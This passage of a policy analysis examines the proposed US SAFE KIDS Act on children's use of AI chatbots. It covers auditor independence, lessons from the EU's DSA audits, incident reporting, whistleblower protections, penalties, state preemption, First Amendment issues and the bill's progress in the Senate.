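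Parents would wait almost two years for the first summary, and possibly much longer. The FTC must first write standards for auditors' independence and conduct, audit methods, adversarial testing and checks on compliance with the rest of the bill. Until it does, nobody can show that they are eligible to conduct an audit. The bill gives the FTC 180 days to set up its incident-reporting system but no deadline for any of these standards.

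The effective date makes this worse because it also applies to the FTC's duties and powers under the bill. Read literally, the bill would not require the FTC to start building the incident-reporting system until the day the system was due, and the agency might not be able to issue binding auditor standards before then either. Congress could bring the FTC's powers into force immediately, set a deadline for the standards, and make the first audits due a year after the standards are final.

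### Who could afford to be independent

An auditor must not have received any funding, compensation or gift from "a provider of an AI chatbot" in the last three years, and must certify that it won't receive any during the audit. The rule covers money from every provider, not just the one under audit, and has no exception for the audit fee.

Read literally, the rule would bar an auditor from accepting a deposit or a monthly payment. The auditor could perhaps bill the day after it finished, because the certification covers only the audit, but that payment would then disqualify it from auditing any chatbot for three years.

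An auditor could therefore work about one year in four. If 200 providers needed audits and each firm could handle five at once, 40 firms would work in any given year, and the industry would need 160 in total. No firm could audit the same chatbot two years in a row, so none could easily check whether a company had fixed the problems found the year before.

Many of the most experienced candidates would be ineligible. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. The accounting firm EY audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube in the first round, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025). Meta and Google own those platforms and also provide chatbots, so their fees would disqualify EY. A university laboratory that had accepted free computing credits from an AI company would probably be ineligible too. A charity with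 no such ties could work for free, but under the bill the provider is expected to pay for the audit.

A court might decide that Congress can't have meant to require a paid audit while barring auditors from being paid for it. Still, the wording is broad, and a company that disliked its audit results could challenge the auditor's eligibility.

The simplest fix would be a narrower rule like Europe's. The Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, lets a platform pay for its audit as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The auditor may not sell the platform other services in the year before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten consecutive years. A similar rule for chatbots would allow for enough auditors, but each company would still choose and pay its own.

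Paying auditors through the FTC would deal with that problem. The provider would pay the agency, which would assign and pay an auditor, so the provider couldn't reward a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. The bill would have to specify that this money doesn't count as compensation from a provider, and the FTC would need staff to run the system.

Congress could also fund audits through a levy on all providers, so that large companies would help pay for small companies' audits. The EU already charges large platforms a fee that covers the cost of supervising them, but not their audits. Kroet (2025) reported that these fees came to €58.2 million in one year and that several platforms had challenged them in court. The EU caps each fee at 0.05% of a platform's worldwide profit. Many AI companies lose money, so an American levy would work better if it were based on revenue or the number of users.

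The best combination is probably to let auditors accept audit fees, bar them for three years from taking any other income from the company they audit, and have the FTC assign the auditors.

### What Europe's audits have found

The DSA's audit rule applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors reported on 19 services in late 2024 and 23 a year later. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 19 of those 23 received a negative overall opinion, although 79% of the opinions on individual obligations were positive and 6% were negative. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of the system.

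The two results are compatible because a platform can get a negative overall opinion for failing only a few obligations. If an audit covered 50 obligations and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion, about 95% of platforms would fail at least one. A parent would learn little from an overall verdict, so the FTC's registry should show results for each safeguard.

Only Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, got a fully positive report in the second round. A few months later, in March 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat and three other pornography sites had failed to protect minors. According to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*, the sites hadn't assessed the risks to minors thoroughly enough. This suggests that a clean audit is weak evidence of safety.

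The first-round audits often accepted a platform's own account of how it protected minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures. Meta's auditors treated the age a user had entered as reasonably certain. Auditors who admitted they couldn't verify something tended to give less favorable opinions than those who made claims without showing their evidence.

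Auditors also avoided some of the most important questions. EY reached no conclusion on 14 of the DSA provisions that apply to Facebook, including the general duty to protect minors, because the Commission was already investigating the company. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for withholding a conclusion on those grounds. TikTok's auditor also declined to judge the platform's protection of minors. In July 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that minors' accounts on TikTok weren't safe enough (*Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

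The audits of X (formerly Twitter) show why it matters who chooses the auditor. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, criticized its handling of risks even though the European Commission was investigating the same subject. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO, which withheld its opinion on the matters under investigation, as Albert (2025) describes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* FTI was already unusual as a strict auditor from outside the three large accounting firms that had conducted 17 of the first 19 audits.

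A strict auditor can't force a company to change, either. FTI also audits Pornhub and has rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

The audits have helped regulators, though. The European Commission relied partly on risk assessments and audit reports from the four pornography sites when it opened its cases against them in 2025, according to its *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA*. The DSA makes platforms publish the audit reports, with some redactions, so outsiders could criticize the audits. Under the SAFE KIDS Act, outsiders would see only summaries.

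Auditors also need specific standards to measure against. The first EU auditors had few benchmarks, but in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that asking users for their age is no longer enough under these guidelines. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines. The FTC could save several years by making its first standards equally specific.

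No reliable public figure exists for the cost of these audits. If four people spent six weeks on a modest chatbot audit at $200 an hour each, their 960 hours would cost $192,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it might bankrupt a two-person startup. Congress could exempt the smallest providers from the full audit and require them to run a standard set of tests instead.

### Using a European audit in the United States

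A provider could satisfy section 7 with an audit under a "comparable" foreign, federal or state law, or with an independent certification, if the FTC approved. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and ChatGPT must meet the DSA's strictest duties by January 2027. OpenAI might therefore ask the FTC to accept its European audit.

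The audit required by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may not cover the conversations most relevant to the bill. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), the audit rule clearly applies to ChatGPT's search function, but whether it applies to ordinary chat is unsettled. The FTC should reject an audit that tests how ChatGPT cites websites but not how it responds to a suicidal 14-year-old.

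This exception is also worded too broadly. A provider with an approved audit would count as complying with all of section 7, including the duties to send the FTC a report and publish a summary. The exception should cover the audit requirement but leave those duties in place.

### Testing a product that keeps changing

Under the timetable, the public summary appears 180 days after the audit ends. A company that updates its chatbot every six weeks would release four more versions in that time. Solarova and colleagues similarly criticize Europe's audits for using financial auditing methods that check systems at a single moment. TikTok's auditors acknowledged that they couldn't get enough evidence about every change to its recommendation system over the year.

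An annual audit can show how one version performed with particular settings. It can also show whether the company retests its chatbot when it makes changes, which is a better guide to how next month's version will perform. An auditor could pick ten of the year's major updates at random and ask for the risk assessment of each. If the company had skipped 20% of those assessments, the auditor would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one missing.

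But good records don't guarantee a safe product, so the auditor should also keep test accounts open all year and repeat the main tests after each major update. Solarova and colleagues recommend testing with simulated users for this reason. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which used such tests, found no sign that TikTok targeted formal advertisements at minors based on their profiles, a practice the DSA bans. But other commercial posts, including undisclosed promotions, were strongly personalized and made up most of the commercial content that minors saw. An auditor who checked only what the DSA defines as advertising would have missed these posts.

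The FTC could require year-round testing in its audit standards without waiting for Congress. Some test accounts should stay active for months, because a chatbot may respond differently to a child who has used it all year than to one who has just started.

### Incident reports between audits

The bill would create two channels for reporting problems as they happen. Each provider would have to give users, parents, teachers, researchers, employees and advocacy groups a way to report child safety incidents. The FTC would run a separate system for reports about harmful or sexual content, manipulative replies and significant failures of age checks or parental settings.

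A father might report that a character had told his daughter to keep their conversations secret. If the company then left the character unchanged, his report would be evidence that the company had acted knowingly or recklessly.

But neither the company nor the FTC would have to answer the father, investigate his report or tell him what had happened. Companies also wouldn't have to forward reports to the FTC or show them to the auditor. Congress could require companies to do both, after removing children's names. The auditor could then use the father's complaint to test whether other characters asked for secrecy.

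Providers would have to give any report to law enforcement on request, and the bill doesn't mention a warrant. This access could help police find an adult who was using a chatbot to exploit children, but it could also deter a 15-year-old from reporting that a chatbot had told her how to buy drugs. Congress could require a court order when a report would incriminate the child who made it.

### Protection for employees

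Employees may know about problems that parents and auditors cannot see, such as a test result that a manager chose to ignore. In 2021 the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen released internal documents showing that the company's systems amplified divisive content. The SAFE KIDS Act would forbid providers from firing, demoting, threatening or otherwise punishing an employee or contractor for lawfully reporting a child safety incident. The bill would also protect an employee who was wrong but whose belief was reasonable. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration before she sought relief.

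The protection covers reports to a supervisor, someone else at the company with authority to act, the FTC or Congress. It doesn't cover reports to journalists, to whom Haugen also gave documents, or to state attorneys general, although several are suing OpenAI.

The most surprising omission from the list is the auditor. If an engineer told the auditor that her company gave its test accounts a safer model, she would have clear protection only if the auditor counted as someone "working for the employer", which is hard to argue about an independent auditor. Congress should add auditors and state attorneys general to the list.

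The bill also gives an engineer who loses her job no clear way to get it back. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud, lets them complain to the Labor Department and win reinstatement and back pay. The SAFE KIDS Act refers to an employee's "rights and remedies" but creates no such procedure, so she would have to find a remedy in another law or rely on the FTC to take up her case.

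## Enforcing the rules: penalties, state law and free speech

Section 8 of the U.S. Senate text makes the FTC the bill's sole enforcer and treats any violation of the bill as a violation of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. This would give the agency more power than it has under Section 5 of the FTC Act alone, because it could seek civil penalties for a first violation and ask a court to order refunds or damages for families.

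### What a violation would cost

The bill would add two penalties, both charged per violation per user. A provider that failed to "implement or maintain any safeguard" would owe $1,000. A provider that willfully broke the rules against sexual exploitation, or willfully submitted materially false or misleading information, would owe $10,000.

If a faulty update stopped the 30-minute notice from appearing for 200,000 children, the provider would owe $200 million at one violation per child. But the bill doesn't define a violation, so the FTC could count every missed notice separately. If each child missed ten, the total would be $2 billion. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the same problem in a state bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

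The number of users who count toward the penalty is also uncertain, because the bill treats unverified users as children. If the faulty update also affected 300,000 adults who had never taken an age check, the FTC could argue that the provider owed another $300 million.

The sponsors' summary on a U.S. Senate website describes penalties of "up to" $1,000 and $10,000, but the bill's text sets fixed amounts, which could put a small company out of business. The $1,000 penalty has no exception for honest mistakes, so a two-person startup whose notice failed for 20,000 children would owe $20 million, even if it fixed the fault the same day. The FTC could settle for less, and a court might find the amount unconstitutionally excessive, but the text gives judges no clear authority to reduce it.

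The sponsors should add "up to" to the bill. They could also apply the factors the FTC Act uses for ordinary civil penalties, including the company's culpability, history and ability to pay.

The penalty for the worst conduct could be much smaller. If a company willfully offered a chatbot that engaged in sexually explicit role-play with 50 children, it would owe $500,000, counting one violation per child. That is a trivial sum for a large AI company. The FTC could also seek ordinary penalties, which the Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* puts at more than $50,000 per violation. For 50 violations, those would add at most a little over $2.5 million.

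The penalty for a false filing is even harder to calculate. If a provider lied in its audit report, the FTC might count every child who used the chatbot, so a million children would mean a $10 billion penalty. The provider could reply that it lied to the FTC and not to any user, so no users should be counted. Congress should set a separate amount for false filings, perhaps as a share of revenue.

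The bill doesn't define "safeguard" either. The term clearly covers the notice and the parental settings, but it may not cover the advertising ban or the annual audit. If it doesn't, a company that skipped its audit would face only the ordinary FTC penalties.

### Who could take a company to court

The bill gives parents no right to sue for a violation, and courts rarely infer such a right when Congress hasn't created one. The bill also gives state attorneys general no role, although COPPA does. The CHATBOT Act as introduced would also let state attorneys general sue, according to eWeek.

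Families and states could still use some other laws to enforce the rules indirectly. In many states, a jury may treat a company's violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence. California's unfair competition law generally lets state officials sue over business practices that violate other laws, including federal ones. Families couldn't sue under the bill itself, so whether they benefit from it might depend on where they live.

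The bill also leaves a gap in enforcement against nonprofits. Its duties apply to any "person" who offers a chatbot, but the FTC would enforce them only within its existing jurisdiction, which generally excludes nonprofits. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that runs a chatbot tutor, might have to meet every duty in the bill with no agency able to enforce them. Congress could close this gap by extending the FTC's jurisdiction to nonprofits for this bill alone.

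### Whether the FTC could do the job

The FTC, which handles consumer protection and antitrust for most of the economy, had about 1,200 employees in 2025, and its leaders planned to reduce that number. The bill would have the agency write auditing standards, review every audit report, run a registry and an incident-reporting system, approve foreign age-check frameworks and answer researchers' requests, but it provides no money for this work.

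The FTC's workload depends mostly on how many providers there are. If 200 providers submitted reports and each report took two weeks of one employee's time, the FTC would need about eight people to review them. But the bill doesn't exempt small companies, and with 5,000 providers, the reviews would take about 200 people, or one in six of the agency's employees. Congress could reduce the workload by letting the FTC review a random sample.

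The FTC has had some success in protecting children's privacy. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in 2022 to pay $275 million over alleged COPPA violations. Disney agreed in 2025 to pay $10 million over its labeling of children's videos on YouTube. Those cases involved relatively concrete questions, such as whether a company had obtained parental consent. Proving that a chatbot's reply promoted "inappropriate emotional dependence" would be harder.

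The FTC has taken fewer actions on chatbots. In January 2025 it referred a complaint to the Justice Department alleging that Snap's My AI chatbot put young users at risk. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, opposed the referral on constitutional grounds. Under Ferguson, the agency ordered the September 2025 study of companion chatbots, which included Snap.

Enforcement may also be vulnerable to political pressure. The FTC Act lets a president remove a commissioner only for cause, but President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in March 2025. That September, the Supreme Court let him keep one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office while it considered her case. The FTC also normally has to offer civil penalty cases to the Justice Department before filing them itself. A president who wanted to protect or punish an AI company could therefore put pressure on either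 agency.

State attorneys general would be a useful check on this. Nine states have sued OpenAI without waiting for a federal chatbot law. Letting them enforce the bill would add investigators at no cost to the FTC, and a company couldn't escape every enforcer by winning over one administration. But fifty offices might interpret the same vague phrase differently. Congress could limit this by requiring states to notify the FTC before suing and letting the agency join the case, as COPPA does.

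The bill would let the FTC write binding rules through the ordinary process of publishing a proposal and considering comments, which is usually much faster than the procedure it must follow for most consumer protection rules. The agency could use this power to define "materially different" or decide how to count missed notices.

### What would happen to state laws

Section 9 would leave in force any state law that is "at least as protective of users" as the bill. Its heading includes the word "preemption", which means that federal law overrides state law, but the section does not expressly override any state law.

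"At least as protective" is hard to apply to laws that are stricter in some ways and looser in others. California's newest chatbot law limits a child to two hours a day unless a parent changes the limit, and the bill has no such limit. But the California law allows some advertising to children that the bill would ban. A company might argue that the California law is less protective overall and so isn't protected by section 9.

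That argument would probably fail. Without an express preemption clause, federal law generally overrides a state law only when a company can't comply with both or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. A company could comply with both laws by limiting children to two hours and showing them no advertisements. Congress could avoid the dispute by directing courts to compare individual provisions rather than whole laws.

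Section 9 also provides that complying with the bill is no defense in a civil or criminal case under another law. If a chatbot that had passed its audit encouraged a boy to kill himself, his parents could still sue under state law. The company could probably show the jury its audit report as evidence that it had been careful, but the report wouldn't end the case.

### State laws already on the books

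New York and California have the most important chatbot safety laws in force as of December 2026. New York's took effect in November 2025. It requires companies offering AI companions to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. Utah has a narrower law on mental health chatbots, which restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. Washington's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

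California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which can include general assistants such as ChatGPT. Companies must publish a protocol for preventing suicide-related content and referring users to crisis services. They must also take reasonable measures against showing sexually explicit images to users they know are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains.

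California has since gone much further with SB 1119, which passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. It was one of 13 children's online safety bills he enacted, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

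The table compares the two California laws with the SAFE KIDS Act. The details of Adam's Law come from the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

| Subject | SB 243 | Adam's Law | SAFE KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | July 2027 | 180 days after enactment |
| Reminder that the chatbot is AI | Every three hours for known minors | "Periodically" for children | Every 30 minutes for children |
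| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes them | Only if a parent sets them |
| Advertising to children | No rule | Allowed if labeled and not based on a profile | Banned |
| Independent audit | None | By 2029, then every two years | Every year |
| Lawsuits by families | Yes | Yes, for actual harm | No |

Adam's Law will replace SB 243's special rules for known minors. It also avoids several of the SAFE KIDS Act's drafting problems. Under its rules, a company that gives every user the children's protections doesn't have to determine anyone's age, so a toy maker wouldn't need an age estimation system. An auditor may accept a fee as long as it doesn't depend on the audit's result. A chatbot may recommend a product when a child explicitly asks for a recommendation, so it could honestly answer a child who asks which running shoes to buy.

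The California law also better protects children whose homes are dangerous. If a child is at imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, the company must either alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It can choose the crisis line when an alert might put the child in serious danger. Congress could adopt all four provisions.

California is stricter in other respects. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be capable of emotion or excessively flattering the child, while the SAFE KIDS Act would in many cases allow a chatbot to act as a teenager's boyfriend.

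### Where the bill's wording came from

The SAFE KIDS Act shares much of its language with California's bills, which grew out of a ballot measure on children and chatbots that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed in early 2026. The two organizations put the measure on hold after child safety and civil society groups objected. The Assembly committee describes SB 1119 and a parallel bill as attempts to build on the measure's framework, which covered age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy, audits and enforcement. The SAFE KIDS Act covers all six subjects.

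The wording of the SAFE KIDS Act is too similar to the June version of SB 1119 to be a coincidence. SB 1119 defined a "covered harm" as one "proximately caused" by a chatbot, including a "highly offensive intrusion" on privacy rights and "adverse discrimination", and the SAFE KIDS Act uses the same phrases. Both bills also list the same five considerations for a risk assessment in the same order, from the likelihood of harm to "relevant academic research and regulatory guidance".

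The federal bill's drafters most likely worked from the ballot measure or from a California bill based on it. This doesn't show that OpenAI wrote the federal bill or supports every part of it. The SAFE KIDS Act would ban all advertising to children, for example, while the June version of SB 1119 restricted only targeted advertising and product advertising during chats.

The history still gives Congress a reason to look closely at enforcement. The advocacy group Children Now criticized the ballot measure for "numerous loopholes" and "serious limitations on the ability to enforce the law". California's legislators let families sue, but the SAFE KIDS Act does not. The legislators also removed the word "proximately", which the federal bill kept, from the final definition of covered harm. Removing it makes it somewhat harder for a company to argue that something else caused a child's suffering.

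### One national rule or many

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, wants any federal chatbot law to be a "national ceiling" that would stop states from adding stricter rules. The SAFE KIDS Act would instead set minimum rules and let states add stricter ones.

The case for a ceiling is that a chatbot works the same way in Ohio as in Oregon, and a company shouldn't have to rebuild it for each state. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that even two California laws could conflict, citing different rules on reminders, separate crisis protocols for the same conversation, and different definitions of sexual content. A large company can hire lawyers to reconcile these rules, but a startup may stop serving children in some states. A single standard would also let researchers compare companies more easily.

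Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. A company facing reminder intervals of 30 minutes, one hour and three hours can use the shortest one everywhere. Differences in audits and risk assessments create more work, because the company may have to document the same safeguard in several ways. Adam's Law reduces this work by accepting assessments and audits done under other laws if they are similar enough. If other states did the same, companies would avoid much of the duplicated work and children would lose no protection.

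The main argument for letting states go further is that they act and correct mistakes faster than Congress. California replaced part of SB 243 less than a year after it was signed, while Congress has left COPPA's age limit at 13 since 1998. State Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote both California laws, argued that California was "filling the regulatory void" left by Washington. If Congress barred stricter state rules and the FTC then failed to enforce the federal ones, children in California could have less protection than they do now.

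A federal floor seems better while so little is known about which safeguards work. One state could require reminders every 30 minutes and another every three hours, and researchers could compare the results. Congress could still set a single national format for audits and incident reports, where uniformity helps everyone and experimentation is less needed.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

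The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, a court usually applies strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most such laws fail this test. A law that restricts speech without regard to its content only has to pass an easier test, intermediate scrutiny.

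Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI produced the best-known ruling on chatbots. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward and wrote that she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. She left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, though some reports said she had ruled that it doesn't. The case settled before she could return to the question, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

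Supporters of regulation argue that nobody is speaking when a chatbot replies, because the company didn't choose the words and may not have been able to predict them. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the Constitution may give less protection to decisions a company leaves to an AI, because the connection to a human's expression is weaker. The Assembly committee's staff adopted this view in July 2026, subject to any authoritative ruling against it. They also noted that an adult who said the banned things to a child would probably face criminal or civil liability.

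The best reply is that a law forbidding a chatbot to explain evolution to a teenager who asks would restrict what she can learn, whoever or whatever wrote the answer. Companies also choose what their chatbots will say, and some of those choices express a point of view. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom the committee quotes in support of regulation, accepts that restricting an AI's speech might violate the rights of human beings.

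Courts may not give all chatbot output the same First Amendment protection. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit concluded in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* that some personalized social media feeds may be expressive, depending on the facts. A similar approach to chatbots might protect a carefully written political character more than an automated plea to keep talking. But a rule that let Congress ban any chatbot answer it disliked seems too dangerous, so the bill's sponsors would be wise to draft it as if the First Amendment applied.

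### Age checks for general-purpose tools

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, its most important ruling on age checks, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 in June 2025 to uphold a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and reasoned that states may keep children away from material that is obscene for them, and that checking adults' ages is an ordinary way to do so.

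The *Paxton* ruling may not extend to ChatGPT. The Texas law covered sites on which more than a third of the material was sexual and harmful to minors. Most of what people ask a general assistant is lawful for children too, so the government has less reason to find out who is asking. NetChoice (2024), a trade association representing companies such as Google and Meta, argued in a challenge to a California social media law that the government may not impede adults' access to speech in order to protect minors. It made that argument before *Paxton* was decided, but the principle still matters for speech that isn't obscene for children.

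The sponsors have a good defense, because the bill wouldn't lock anyone out. An adult who refused an age check could still use the children's version for help with taxes, recipes or French verbs. The provider could also estimate ages from behavior, without asking most adults for a document. Giving companies California's choice between checking ages and protecting everyone would strengthen this defense, because they could avoid age checks altogether.

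But the children's version would withhold some speech that adults have a right to receive. A novelist who refused an age check might not get help with a battle scene. Someone with an embarrassing illness might get only advice to see a doctor, because the bill bars a chatbot from attempting to diagnose a child. Errors in age estimation would also leave some adults with the children's version even if they agreed to a check.

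The most relevant appeals court ruling so far favors the government, at least for now. In March 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit lifted an order blocking the age estimation requirement in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law on online services that children are likely to use. NetChoice had challenged the requirement on its face, so it had to show that a substantial number of the requirement's applications were unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones, and it hadn't gathered enough evidence to do so.

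A company could still challenge such a requirement as it applies to a particular product. According to Privacy World's *The Future of the CA Age Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026), the court left room for challenges to age checks that "prevent access to content or require data collection". The SAFE KIDS Act could do both. Its age rules would probably survive an immediate challenge to the whole system, but they would be more vulnerable to a suit by an adult who could show which specific topics a chatbot had refused to discuss.

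### Risk assessments and vague rules

The bill's risk assessments may be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than its age checks. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked the part of California's design code that required companies to assess and mitigate the risk of children encountering harmful material, concluding that it probably violated the First Amendment. The order remains in place. Companies could argue that the SAFE KIDS Act would similarly force them to give opinions about which speech harms children and then suppress that speech. Keeping the assessments confidential might not help, because California's reports were confidential too.

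The sponsors could reply that the California rule mostly concerned other people's posts, while a chatbot company would be testing its own product. Checking whether a chatbot gives out a disconnected crisis number is more like an ordinary safety test than like judging a stranger's opinions. The distinction is persuasive, but the bill would be legally safer if it required companies to publish their test methods and results rather than "any child safety risk" they had identified.

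The other main threat is vagueness. A law is unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it forbids, and courts are stricter about this when speech is involved, because people may censor themselves. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit kept in place an order blocking California's limits on using children's data and on manipulative design. The court found the terms "materially detrimental", "best interests" and "well-being" too vague (Marmor, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*).

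The SAFE KIDS Act mostly avoids those terms, but some of its own terms are no clearer. A company can't easily tell when role-play "materially interferes with real-world relationships" or when a design "interferes with" a child's autonomy. The California coalition raised a similar objection to the phrase "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological and emotional harm", because children vary so much in age and resilience. ITIF's *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* warns that vague duties in a different Senate proposal could lead online services to remove useful material on mental health and eating disorders.

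Other parts of the bill are more precise. It defines disordered eating by "widely adopted clinical standards", and its content bans apply only to providers that act knowingly or recklessly, which gives some protection to companies that misunderstand the bans in good faith. FTC rules could clarify the remaining terms. In its 2025 decision, the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that "addictive feed" was too vague, so a phrase that sounds subjective can survive a vagueness challenge. Johnson (2026) notes in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the court has largely rejected the industry's attempts to strike down two California laws. Johnson advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting one of those laws.

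### Which content bans are most at risk

Even a clear ban can violate the First Amendment. The rules on child sexual abuse material and obscenity are the most likely to survive a legal challenge, because the Constitution protects neither.

The ban on encouraging suicide is less certain to survive a legal challenge. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a state ban on encouraging or advising suicide but allowed the state to punish people who assist one. The case involved a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. The government's interest is stronger when the listener is a child, and a chatbot's output is less clearly an expression of opinion than a person's speech. A court would therefore probably uphold the ban if a chatbot told a 13-year-old to die. It might not if a chatbot helped a 17-year-old write a sympathetic poem about a character's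 suicide and the FTC treated the poem as promotion.

The ban on graphic violence is the provision courts are most likely to strike down. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court found no tradition of specially restricting children's access to depictions of violence, and pointed to the violence in *Grimm's Fairy Tales*. A chatbot that tells a violent story looks much like a violent game. The sponsors could argue that a chatbot adapts its story to each child and might draw the child in more deeply, but the Court was not persuaded by a similar argument that games are interactive.

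Section 10 would keep the rest of the bill in force if a court struck down one provision. Even so, Congress could avoid years of litigation by removing the graphic violence ban before passing the bill. Without that ban, providers would still have to mitigate the risk of severe psychological harm, and the separate ban on encouraging physical harm to others would cover a chatbot that urged a boy to attack his classmates.

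## Getting the provisions through Congress

The Senate has not voted on the SAFE KIDS Act itself, either in committee or on the floor. In August 2026 the Commerce Committee added four of the Act's provisions to the CHATBOT Act. On the same day the committee approved Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which contains some similar rules. Neither bill appears to require the risk assessments, annual audits or age estimation that much of the SAFE KIDS Act depends on.

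### Why sponsors give up their own bill

A new Senate bill goes to a committee, whose chair largely decides which bills it considers. At a meeting called a markup, the members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. The Senate can then pass it quickly if no senator objects. If one does, the bill usually takes days of scarce floor time and needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The House must also pass the same text. The bill then needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

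Most bills never get past the first step, so sponsors often let a committee move their provisions into a bill with better prospects. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had already introduced the CHATBOT Act with Curtis, Schiff and Brian Schatz. The SAFE KIDS Act was 43 days old when the committee met and wasn't on the agenda. Curtis could send some of his ideas to the floor that summer by helping to write a substitute amendment, which replaces a bill's whole text, but he had to accept a bill built around Cruz's approach.

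### From March to August

Markey introduced his bill on March 25, three months before the SAFE KIDS Act. According to LegisLetter's *S. 4199*, Markey's bill already barred product promotion to minors and required a notice at least every 30 minutes. The Commerce Committee therefore can't have taken the advertising ban from Curtis and Schiff, although Curtis's office lists the ban among his priorities that advanced.

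The CHATBOT Act followed on April 28. Two days later, the Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 for Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban minors from companion chatbots. According to Roll Call, the committee first amended the bill to require age checks only for companion chatbots, not general models. The earlier version would also have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that merely posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors. The amended bill would make it a crime for a company to knowingly offer a chatbot that has sexually explicit conversations with minors or pressures them to kill themselves.

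Curtis and Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act on June 23. On June 29 the House passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills, under a procedure requiring a two-thirds vote. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the package includes rules on obscenity and the House's version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a long-debated bill that mainly concerns social media. It also has some rules for chatbots.

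On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved four bills by voice vote: the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act, the Senate's version of KOSA and a bill on AI toys, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. A voice vote doesn't record individual positions, so it shows that nobody wanted to stop the bills in committee but not how hard anyone would work to pass them.

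The toy bill would require a study and an action plan, so it would place no new duties on companies that sell talking toys. The SAFE KIDS Act, however, would treat those toys as chatbots.

### Four provisions in the CHATBOT Act

Curtis told the committee that Cruz had "incorporated several ideas" from the SAFE KIDS Act. The Office of Senator John Curtis lists four, and its descriptions are narrower than the original provisions in most respects:

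| Subject | SAFE KIDS Act | CHATBOT Act after the markup |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At least every 30 minutes | "Regular" notices |
| Suicide | No encouraging or promoting suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | No materially assisting a minor in planning or attempting suicide |
| Sexual content | No sexually explicit conduct | No obscene material |
| Alert to a parent | Imminent risk of suicide, or a covered harm connected with the chatbot | A minor asks about committing suicide |

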